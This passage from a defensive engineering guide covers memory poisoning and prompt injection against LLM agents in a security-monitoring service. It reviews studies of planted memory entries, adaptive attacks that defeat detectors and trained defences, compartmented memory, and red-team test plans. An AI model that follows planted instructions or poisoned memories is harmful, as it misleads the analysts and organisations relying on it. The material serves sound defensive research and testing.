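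MINJA got its records into memory 98.2 per cent of the time and produced the attacker's reasoning 76.8 per cent of the time in tests on agents for shopping, health records and quiz questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. But *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises the tests as idealised and found the attack far less effective when the memory already held legitimate records, as it would in a service that has been running for months.

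Outsiders can't question the agents in the example service. The closest they can come is to get text into a customer's ticket, because the archive of past cases quotes tickets and the correlator consults that archive for guidance.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten undefended agents, which answered 91 to 97 per cent of tasks correctly with clean memories. When their memory contained a poisoned entry, they switched to the attacker's answer in 55 to 67 per cent of cases. Poisoned entries that arrived through tool results or from other agents did more damage than those from users, and a monitoring service gets nearly all its memory entries through those two channels.

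*InjecMEM* (2026) attacked memory systems that merge and reorganise their entries, which tends to weaken planted text. It used a model's gradients to search for wording that survives this. Against one such system, MemoryOS, it reports retrieval rates of up to 35.4 per cent and attack success of up to 76.6 per cent. The success rate is higher than the retrieval rate, so it presumably counts only cases in which the system had retrieved the planted memory.

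Commercial assistants have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about the user. Warnings in the prompt helped some models but not others.

### How many sessions one entry can reach

Suppose each of the five agents in the undefended service runs 40 sessions a day and a note stays in the shared memory for 30 days.

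| Who can load the entry | Calculation | Sessions it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents, for 30 days | 5 × 40 × 30 | 6,000 |
| All five agents, for 7 days | 5 × 40 × 7 | 1,400 |
| One agent, for 30 days | 1 × 40 × 30 | 1,200 |
| One agent, for 7 days | 1 × 40 × 7 | 280 |

Confining the entry to one agent and deleting it after a week cuts its reach by about 95 per cent. In both cases the reach is an upper limit, because an entry can only affect sessions that retrieve it. If 2 per cent of sessions concern the address in the false note, the shared entry could mislead an agent in about 120 sessions and the confined one in about six.

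Six chances could still be enough, because at MemPoison's rates an undefended agent would probably follow the entry in three or four of them. Having fewer chances mainly limits how far the error spreads before someone notices and how much work the cleanup takes.

### Dividing the store

The redesigned service still has one memory, although the tool firewall limits which agents can read from it and write to it. Dividing the memory takes six steps.

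1. Split the notes by agent, task and trust level. The correlator's notes on one case shouldn't load when it works on another, and a claim from a web page shouldn't sit beside a fact that staff have confirmed.
2. Let the runtime, the software that runs the agents, choose the compartment. It knows which agent is logged in, which case is open and what the agent has read. If the model chose, a planted instruction could tell it to file a note under "confirmed".
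3. Check every write. Notes need a fixed format, and software should compare any claim about the agent's own work, such as a log search that found nothing, with the tool firewall's log.
4. Attach provenance labels. A note takes the least trusted label of anything in the context when the agent wrote it.
5. Set an expiry date, and let no note outlive the notes it came from. Otherwise the correlator could load a false note on its sixth day, write a new one that repeats the claim and so keep it alive indefinitely.
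6. Control promotion. A note moves to a store that other agents read only if an analyst approves it or ordinary code finds that it meets a written rule.

For the example service, the result might look like this.

| Compartment | Who writes to it | Who reads it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted records | Software, from the extractor's answers | Correlator, for the case in hand; the corroboration program | 30 days |
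| Case notes | Correlator | Correlator, on that case only | 7 days |
| Findings | Correlator, in a fixed format | Reporter and responder | 7 days |
| Confirmed facts | Analysts | Correlator, reporter and responder | Until an analyst's next review, 90 days at most |

The corroboration rule looks back 30 days, but ordinary code applies it, so no model has to load the older records.

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to enforce the second step in a bank's security centre. Whenever a person, an alert or a timer starts some work, the runtime creates a "Security Context", a record of the organisation, the user's role, the data and tools the work may use, and when that permission ends. Nothing can change the record while the work is under way, and components may pass on a narrower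 version but not a broader one. The runtime blocks any memory read or write that lacks a Security Context or falls outside its scope.

The design gives each agent its own memory and keeps approved knowledge in an institutional memory. When an analyst corrects an agent, the correction goes into that agent's memory and becomes a candidate for the institutional one. An analyst must countersign every write to either memory. An append-only log records every access and refusal.

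Nobody has tested this design. Fatouros and colleagues set out pass marks for it, such as refusing every out-of-scope request, but say they haven't carried out the evaluation. The Security Context also addresses only requests outside the permitted scope. If a false note is within the scope of what the correlator may read, the design relies on other safeguards, such as injection detection and human review.

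Separating the agents' memories has drawbacks, mostly for the correlator, which can fail to link events that happen weeks apart. Suppose an intruder tries a stolen password in week one, fails, and returns in week five with a better one. The first attempt produced a minor alert and a case note that has since expired. No analyst opened a case, so the archive of past cases doesn't contain it. The correlator's log searches cover seven days at most, so it treats the second attempt as new.

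A small table of numbers can restore part of the lost history. Ordinary code records the dates of the first and latest alerts for each address and machine, along with the number of alerts. An outsider can raise the counts by sending more traffic, but can't put an instruction in them. The correlator would see that the address first appeared 30 days ago, and an analyst could search further back.

The service will also repeat work. If an analyst explains in March that a noisy scanner belongs to the organisation's auditors, the correlator will flag the scanner again in April unless the analyst promotes that explanation to a confirmed fact. Teams will be tempted to promote everything to save time, which would recreate the old shared memory.

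### Keeping tool results out of the working context

AgentSys, the system that Wen and colleagues built, divides the memory of a single task. It handles each tool call as follows.

1. The main agent chooses a tool. Before it sees any result, it declares which fields it wants back and their types, for instance a name and an email address, both as text.
2. The tool runs, and its raw output goes to a new worker agent. The worker sees that output, the declared fields and a short list of the calls made so far. It doesn't see the user's request or the main agent's history.
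3. The worker fills in the fields. If it needs another tool to do so, that call gets a worker of its own.
4. When a worker proposes a call that could change something or send data, a model called the validator checks it against the user's request. The validator doesn't see raw tool output, though the arguments it checks may contain words copied from that output.
5. If the validator refuses, another model deletes instruction-like passages from the output and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of times.
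6. The worker returns its answer, and the system discards the worker's context. The main agent keeps only the answer.

The paper's abstract describes the returned values as "schema-validated", meaning checked against the declared fields, but the test it then describes is looser. The main agent accepts any correctly formed JSON, a standard format for structured data, and a text field can contain a whole sentence of instructions. The example service's extractor form is stricter because it checks each value.

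Wen and colleagues ran AgentSys on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, then removed its parts in turn.

| Version | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66% | 48.27% | 63.54% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.78% | 52.87% | 64.36% |
| Without isolated workers | 8.62% | 50.19% | 62.49% |
| Without the validator, all output cleaned | 0.18% | 53.16% | 50.85% |
| Without the cleaning step | 1.54% | 52.53% | 57.66% |
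| Isolated workers only | 2.19% | 52.61% | 56.10% |

Isolation provides most of the protection in AgentSys. It is less clear why AgentSys completes slightly more clean tasks than an undefended agent. The AgentSys paper attributes this to the main agent's shorter context, but isolation alone lowered benign utility by more than seven points, so the validator and the cleaning step must matter too.

In the same test, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30 per cent of the clean tasks. A competing team obtained that figure using a small model, which may be poor at writing the programs that CaMeL needs. On Agent Security Bench, 4.25 per cent of attacks succeeded against AgentSys.

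The researchers also wrote an attack aimed at the returned fields, which succeeded 1.43 per cent of the time. When a program kept refining the planted text, the rate rose to 2.06 per cent overall and 6.94 per cent in the banking tasks. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

In the example service, this design suits the correlator's log searches. A worker could read the raw entries and return only times, counts and addresses, so no user-agent string would reach the correlator. Ordinary code should check those values, as it does for the extractor. The tool firewall is still necessary because the validator checks only the workers' calls, not the main agent's. AgentSys also works only within one task, so it doesn't protect notes the correlator saves for next week.

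### Checking notes as they move between agents

MAPLE-Guard covers those notes. It checks an entry at four points: when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from a private to a shared store, and when a different agent reuses it. The first three checks use a risk score between 0 and 1, which fixed rules calculate without a language model:

```
risk = 0.24 × origin
     + 0.20 × history of hand-overs between agents
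     + 0.14 × claims to be verified
     + 0.14 × instructions
     + 0.12 × wording that dictates an answer
     + 0.10 × trigger phrases
     + 0.04 × repetition of one answer
     + 0.02 × distrust of the agent that wrote it
```

The guard keeps an entry out of the shared store at a score of 0.34 and stops agents from retrieving it at 0.48. Further rules apply regardless of the score. After each task, the guard raises its trust in the entries the agents used if the task succeeded and lowers it if the task failed.

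Xiong and colleagues tested groups of eight agents, three of which the attacker controlled. They measured damage as the share of the other agents' final answers that both drew on poisoned memory and failed the task. This metric is narrower than the attack success rate used elsewhere, and it doesn't measure whether the attacker got the intended result.

| Test and attack | Qwen3.5-122B: damage without / with guard | Gemma 4 31B: damage without / with guard |
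|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, MINJA | 51.4% / 0.3% | 75.1% / 5.8% |
| Long user histories, MemoryGraft | 38.2% / 0.9% | 67.8% / 0.7% |
| App use, AgentPoison | 34.7% / 0.2% | 68.8% / 0.0% |
| Common-sense questions, prompt injection | 37.7% / 23.6% | 28.7% / 21.8% |
| Tool use, tool attack | 20.6% / 4.9% | 84.4% / 56.1% |

The guard works best against attacks that go through memory, as in the first three rows. G-Safeguard, which monitors messages, cut damage in the app-use test from 34.7 to 22.9 per cent with Qwen but made no difference with Gemma.

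In a separate app-use test with Gemma, damage was 0.1 per cent with the full guard and 21.6 per cent with a version that checked entries only at retrieval. In the test on long histories, removing the check on promotion raised damage from 0.9 to 14.5 per cent, more than removing any other check. This result supports putting the strictest control between private and shared notes.

However, the guard learned from the benchmark's answer key whether each task had succeeded. Without that feedback, damage in the app-use test rose from 0.1 to 16.3 per cent. The higher figure is the better guide, because a security team often doesn't find out for weeks whether an alert was harmless. The attacker also knew nothing about the guard, and several of the eight signals search for fixed phrases that a reworded entry could avoid.

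MAPLE-Guard does not promote any entry marked as coming from outside, whatever its score. This would cause trouble in a monitoring service, where nearly everything the extractor records comes from outside. In the example service, an analyst or the corroboration rule would need to clear a record before it could be promoted, as in the sixth design step.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *A-MemGuard*, comparing memories with each other. They argue that a planted record can look harmless by itself and do damage only in a particular situation. The agent then stores the bad outcome as a precedent, which makes the same mistake more likely next time. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the system retrieves several related memories, works out the reasoning each would lead to, and drops those that differ too much from the rest. It keeps the rejected reasoning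 in a second store, as lessons that help the agent correct itself later.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by over 95 per cent with little loss of utility. But the defence assumes that most retrieved memories are genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent forgeries, so that the genuine entry is the one that differs.

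Small compartments also limit this method, because the correlator may find only one earlier note on a case and have nothing to compare it with. The version of A-MemGuard tested in *MemForm* (2026) skips the comparison when it finds a single record. That would happen often in the example service, so a comparison is more useful as a check on promotion, where several notes about the same address come together.

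The rival defence, SENTINEL, looks for signs that an entry imitates the agent's earlier reasoning, such as a false record that the agent has already checked an address. When *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) gave a language model the list of signs and asked it to reword the forged entries, SENTINEL stopped none of them on any model tested. Checking entries against a record of what the agent had done reduced attack success to zero and raised no false alarms in nine combinations of model and scenario. The third design step uses the same idea, but it can't catch a false claim if a tool really did return it.

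### Removing a bad entry

If an analyst finds that a note in the correlator's memory is based on a planted report, deleting the note isn't enough, because other notes, a briefing and perhaps a block may depend on it.

1. Suspend the entry so that no agent can load it, and keep a copy as evidence.
2. Trace back to the item it came from, then find every other record taken from that item.
3. Trace forward to everything the agents produced with any of those records in context.
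4. Withdraw all of it, including notes that don't repeat the false claim, since nobody can tell which passages influenced a model.
5. Run the affected cases again from the stored originals, without the planted item, and compare the results.
6. Put right what the service did in the meantime. Staff can restore a block, but they can only correct a briefing that people have already read.

The forward trace is a simple loop:

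```
affected = the bad entry and every record from the same source
repeat until nothing new appears:
    find each session that had an affected entry in its context
    add every note, briefing and tool call from those sessions
```

Small compartments save the most work here. If each session writes five notes, the six sessions that loaded the confined entry leave 30 notes to withdraw. The 120 sessions that loaded the shared entry leave 600, which other agents may have loaded in turn.

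The trace works only if the runtime kept the right logs. Shah and Kathrotia list what it should record each time information moves between an agent's context, its memory and the outside world. For this purpose, the essential records are:

- for each note, the agent that wrote it, its labels, and the identifiers and fingerprints of its sources
- for each session, which notes the runtime loaded
- for each merger of notes, which ones went in and which ones the result replaced
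- for each action, its arguments, the approval behind it and the entries that influenced it
- for each saved state, an identifier that staff can use to return to it.

Merging memories needs particular care. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost the limits on how far to trust it. The agents must not have access to the log. Each record should include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that any deletion or alteration can be detected.

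Shah and Kathrotia tested their logging on 240 scripted runs, half of them with a fault such as a planted instruction or an incomplete rollback. With the full records, an automatic trace found the step where the fault began in 98.3 per cent of the faulty runs. Without the links between pieces of information and their sources, it found the step in 48.3 per cent. With only a log of tool calls, it found the step in 16.7 per cent, so the tool firewall's log wouldn't be enough for an investigation. The researchers chose the faults and designed the records to reveal them, so a real investigation would probably be less successful.

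The records averaged 524 bytes. If each of the service's 10,000 daily items causes five transfers, the log grows by about 26 megabytes a day, which is trivial. The stored originals take more space, and the service must keep each one as long as any note depends on it.

After withdrawing a memory entry, staff should also end every session that loaded it and clear the model server's cache before they run the cases again. The server can save time by keeping its intermediate calculations on earlier text, and these can remain after software has removed the text from the prompt. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which these leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache corrected all 25.

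## Testing the whole design

The example service now has a screen, a reader agent, a tool firewall, analysts who approve changes, and a divided memory. Researchers have mostly tested such defences one at a time, on office tasks, with attacks written in advance. Those tests can't show whether one planted text could get past several defences at once, so the team has to attack its own system before relying on it.

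### The test cases

The tests should run on a copy of the service with a simulated firewall and fake internal data. Each of the attacker's five aims needs its own attacks and its own success criterion.

| Aim | What the testers plant | When the attacker has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgement | False authority or forged structure in logs of known intrusions | The briefing omits or plays down the intrusion |
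| Unauthorised action | Reports and log entries that give a plausible reason to lift a block | A rule changes without a matching approval |
| Data leak | Text that asks for internal details | A decoy machine name leaves the service |
| Lasting change to memory | A false claim about an address | A later session relies on the claim |
| Spread to other agents | A harmless marker phrase, with a request to repeat it | The marker reaches an agent that never read the item |

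The harmless test cases should also be hard, including advisories full of commands, articles that quote injections, a vendor's correction of a false listing, and logs of a scan by the organisation's own auditors. A screen that correctly passes invitations and invoices might still wrongly hold half of these.

The testers also need high-impact changes that an analyst has approved, all of which should go through. For each one, they need a matching change with a different address or an expired approval, which the tool firewall should refuse.

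Testing attacks on memory takes several sessions. The testers plant a false report on day 1 of a simulated calendar, delete the source, and open related cases on days 2, 8 and 31. Case notes should be gone by day 8 and extracted records by day 31, so the last two dates test expiry as well as separation.

Testers should first run every attack as fixed text. A program that knows the defences should then rewrite the attacks that failed, and people who have read the design documents should try to get past any defences that remain unbroken. Finally, the testers should repeat the runs with one defence removed at a time.

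### What counts as a pass

The service should make no mistakes in decisions that ordinary software makes. The redrawn service allows 15 of 72 agent-tool pairings, so a script can try the other 57, and the service should refuse them all. Even one unapproved change to a blocking rule is a bug, and the team should fix it and run all the tests again.

A model's judgement will sometimes fail, so the team should set limits on failure before the tests begin. For example, it might allow planted text to hide at most 2 per cent of the intrusions that the service would otherwise report, and require the service to complete at least 95 per cent of the legitimate tasks that the undefended version completes. The right limits depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

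The limit on attacks should apply to the upper end of a confidence interval, because a short run of tests can go well by luck. When no attack succeeds in n trials, the upper end of the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is:

```
upper bound = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

n = 240:   3.84 / 243.84 = 1.58%
```

In NetInjectBench, no attack succeeded against the approval-record gate in 240 trials. If the true success rate were 1.58 per cent, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.9842¹⁰⁰, or about 80 per cent.

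| Trials with no successful attack | Upper bound | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% | 99.9% |
| 240 | 1.58% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 32% |
| 4,000 | 0.10% | 9% |
| 40,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The service may still pass if a few attacks succeed. With a limit of 2 per cent, it could pass with up to 11 successful attacks in 1,000 trials.

These bounds assume that the trials are independent. If a team runs 24 wordings ten times each, it has 240 results but closer to 24 independent trials, and the upper bound for 24 trials is 13.8 per cent. The bounds also assume that real attacks resemble the ones in the test. This assumption is weaker, because an attacker keeps changing the text until something works rather than picking at random from the testers' list.

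### Why fixed attack sets mislead

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, attacking each with methods adapted to it. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success near zero. Ten of the defences target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers from a model.

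The automated attacks all work in a loop. A program proposes a text, scores the defended system's response, keeps the most promising texts and uses them to produce the next ones. The researchers used three versions of this loop:

- Search: a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts.
- Reinforcement learning: the attacking model itself is trained on its scores.
- Gradients: the program uses the target model's internal calculations to choose which words to change.

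They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the retrieved text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised passage to the prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
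| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to obey only the user's part of the input | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections with a separate model | Search | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate model | Search | 71% |
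| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Benchmarks and measures differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. But fixed attacks had clearly made them look stronger than they were. On AgentDojo's own attacks, only 2 per cent had succeeded against Meta SecAlign, and as few as 1 per cent against spotlighting and sandwiching.

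In a selected set of scenarios that both attempted, the search program succeeded in 69 per cent and the human competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend giving human testers full details of the defences.

Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag far more harmless text. More training examples may not solve this problem. In a monitoring service, the false alarms would go to the reviewers' queue.

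The attackers in the study had advantages that a stranger sending web requests would lack. For example, the search program received each detector's confidence score. But an attacker who guesses which detector a service uses can often download or buy the same one and practise on it. The attack programs used in testing should therefore get more feedback than the service would give an outsider.

### Defences outside the model

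All 12 defences rely on a model to recognise or resist the attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) examines whether out-of-band defences, which are checks outside the model such as a tool firewall, resist attacks better. It tests only one, Progent, whose rules a model updates during the task.

These updates are an obvious target because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, Progent feeds unrestricted tool results to the model that changes the rules. Narisetty and colleagues tried to get this model to allow a harmful action by writing an attack that presented the action as a necessary step that already had permission. They ran the attack three times on three groups of AgentDojo tasks, with the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent.

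| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent blocked most attacks, but the test was mild. The office tasks can't show whether it works, since no attack on them succeeded even without a defence. Excluding them, the three averages are 38.7, 6.4 and 4.0 per cent. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their disguise also made the planted text less persuasive to the agent, which would explain why the adapted attack did worse than the standard one. They work for a company that builds its own security tools on this kind of defence, and the study hasn't been peer-reviewed.

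Their result also conflicts with the ROPE study described earlier, in which an adaptive attack did far better against Progent than against ROPE. This may be because Progent's rules can change during the task, whereas ROPE settles its rules before the task begins.

Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack that uses only tools the agent is already allowed to call. This case matters most for the example service, because lifting blocks is part of the responder's job. The testers should therefore concentrate on trying to get a harmful change approved, by planting evidence that would mislead an analyst.

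In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result from outside checks. Their benchmark gives the agent a single tool, a command line that can read files, install software and contact other machines. The researchers wrote a version of Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL that inspect each command, and tested both with five models. Neither reduced attack success measurably. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, attack success rose from 6.5 per cent without a defence to 27.1 per cent with the Progent version. That version also cut utility by about two-thirds or more on three of the four models for which they measured it.

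The scoring may explain part of this. A model judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's decisions, so an attempt could count as a success even if the check blocked the command. The example service's testers should record what an agent tried to do separately from what happened.

The single tool is probably another reason. A rule that lets an agent edit files will often permit a harmful edit too, while a rule for a tool that changes one blocking rule can be exact. The results for shell commands are a reason not to give any agent in the service a general command line, but they are weaker evidence about a tool firewall for 12 narrow tools.

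Overall, the studies support using ordinary software to check actions against fixed rules and trusted records. No published attack appears to have broken such a check where the records were sound and the tools were limited in what they could do, though few researchers have tried hard. Prompt warnings, trained resistance and detectors stop crude attacks, but all of them failed against determined attackers.

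### Faults in the benchmarks

A benchmark with a fixed attack set should at least measure correctly what happens during those attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* audits three widely used benchmarks and finds faults in all of them.

In AgentDojo, some planted texts overwrite information that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent can't finish the task even if it ignores the attack. Some success checks are also too rigid. In one task, the agent has to send someone a summary of an article, but an agent that sends the right summary and then a second message fails, because the check requires exactly one new message in the recipient's inbox. Correcting such faults raised the utility under attack of undefended GPT-4o from 60.87 to 72.19 per cent.

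Agent Security Bench has a more serious fault. It adds the attacker's tools to the set an agent has chosen and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When GPT-4o chose its own tools, with the attacker's tools still available, attack success fell from 73.58 to 9.25 per cent. Most of the original figure therefore came from the benchmark's design, and a defence that scores well on the benchmark may have done little against injection.

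Its utility score is also unreliable. The tools return the same answer whatever the agent asks, and the benchmark checks only whether the agent called the right ones, so one Llama model got a perfect score by calling every tool at every step.

InjecAgent does not measure utility, and its attacks are weak. They succeeded against undefended GPT-4o only 8.3 per cent of the time, and the set meant to be stronger succeeded only 3.8 per cent of the time. The researchers advise against using InjecAgent or the original Agent Security Bench for future evaluations and have published corrected versions of AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench.

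A team can easily make the same mistakes in its own tests. Testers should add the planted text to a log entry without removing the evidence of the intrusion, because without that evidence the service would fail even if it ignored the planted text. They should score each briefing by whether it reports the intrusion, not by how many messages the service sent.

The same researchers built a stronger three-stage attack and tested it on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Each later stage runs only if the earlier ones fail. The first stage uses AgentDojo's own texts. The second uses seven templates that disguise the instruction as trustworthy background information. In the third, a language model given information about the defence rewrites the text up to ten times, using feedback from earlier failures.

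| Defence | Stage 1 | Added in stage 2 | Added in stage 3 | Total attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Output filter | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor uses a language model to find and delete injections. Almost all the attacks that beat it used fixed templates, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to adapt. The output filter let through 30 per cent, though it had let nothing through in the main AgentDojo test. A patient attacker could try more than ten rewrites and would probably get more through. The same people designed the attack and the filter, and an outsider might have tried harder to break it.

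### Harder tasks and different software

Newer benchmarks change the legitimate tasks more than the attacks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that an agent can't plan fully in advance. Each task includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first, so a defence that ignores every outside instruction will fail. The table gives results for GPT-4o, except in the last row, where the defence is itself a model.

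| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% |
| Spotlighting | 55.00% | 52.24% | 27.61% |
| Protect AI detector | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.85% |
| Prompt Guard 2 detector | 60.00% | 20.80% | 27.15% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Progent | 6.67% | 5.83% | 1.69% |
| DRIFT | 30.00% | 27.09% | 0.83% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.00% | 53.35% | 8.98% |

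CaMeL stopped every attack and completed no tasks, because it writes its whole program before it reads anything. DRIFT also plans ahead but lets a model approve departures from the plan, and it kept about half of the undefended agent's utility. Prompt Guard 2 did well without an attack, but when one arrived it discarded the entire tool result, including the information the agent needed. The example service's screen therefore cuts out only the suspicious passage where it can.

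These results are too pessimistic for routine monitoring, where most items go through the same few steps. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which rules out the approvals that the example service depends on. AgentDyn's tasks are still a good model for the testers' harmless cases involving unusual incidents. Its attacks are less useful because they all follow one well-known pattern, and Li and colleagues call them weak against the latest models.

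INFUSE tests something closer to log reading, with 40 coding and administration tasks and 56 attacks that plant text in file names, configuration files, archives and command output. Across 19 models without defences, attacks succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time on average. Nguyen and colleagues tried several defences on a harder selection, where attacks succeeded 58.2 per cent of the time without defences. Repeated warnings in the prompt reduced this to 14.3 per cent, but two safety classifiers made for chatbots only reduced it to about 44 per cent. The attacks were fixed, so the warnings would probably do worse against an attacker who adapted to them, as prompt defences did in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

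Three of INFUSE's other findings matter for anyone designing a test.

- The automatic judge missed many successful attacks. In a sample that people also labelled, GPT-4o-mini failed to spot 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent had complied. A majority vote of three models from different companies agreed with the people much more closely.
- Results didn't carry over well between agent programs. When the researchers replayed successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI with the same models, only 102 of 456 worked again.
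- A low rate can have an innocent cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success, 3.2 per cent, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, so the researchers don't count this as resistance.

A model's published score is no substitute for testing the service that uses it. People should also check a sample of the automatic judge's verdicts, particularly on runs it marked as safe.

### When several defences fail together

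Suppose the screen misses 5 per cent of attacks, the extractor's form lets through 10 per cent, and the tool firewall and the analyst together miss 2 per cent. The chance that an attack gets past all three layers depends on how often they fail on the same attacks.

```
failures unrelated:        0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 0.01%
failures overlap fully:    the smallest of the three rates, or 2%
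```

With 1,000 planted items a day, this is the difference between one successful attack every ten days and 20 a day. Multiplying the three rates is correct only if attacks that beat one defence are no more likely than other attacks to beat the next.

That is unlikely here. A false threat report written like honest research contains no commands, so the screen passes it. Its false address fits the extractor's form, and the report gives the analyst a believable reason to approve blocking that address. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks got past the target model and its detectors at the same time, even when they combined several detectors.

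Repeated attempts aren't independent either, as the figures for Claude Opus 5 showed, and this helps the defender because the attacker succeeds less often than independent attempts would. The gap is wider in Anthropic's figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which Narisetty and colleagues quote. The attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and 63.0 per cent with 100, when independent attempts would have reached 99 per cent. The 80 per cent in the earlier calculation is therefore too high if the service behaves in the same way.

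To measure the overlap, the testers can save every attack that gets past the screen, then measure what share of those also gets past the form and what share of the attacks that pass both leads to a harmful change. If 5 per cent of attacks get past the screen, 40 per cent of those get past the form, and 50 per cent of those lead to a harmful change, the combined rate is 1 per cent, or 100 times what the simple multiplication suggests.

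To measure what each defence contributes, the testers run the same attacks on the complete service and on versions that each lack one defence, which may be the screen, the fixed form, the tool firewall, the approvals or the divided memory. If attack success stays the same without the divided memory, the attacks may have been too short for it to matter. The program that rewrites attacks should also start afresh on each version, because an attack tuned to the complete service may not be the strongest against a weaker version.

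No published test appears to have combined a tool firewall, quarantine and separated memory on a monitoring system. The closest in design is the AgentSys evaluation, which removed the system's parts in turn, but it used office tasks and kept nothing in memory between them. Pasquini and colleagues attacked agents that read real application logs, but they tested only their own defence. INFUSE covers more places where an attacker could plant text than either, but it tests each defence separately and has no attacks that persist in memory between tasks.
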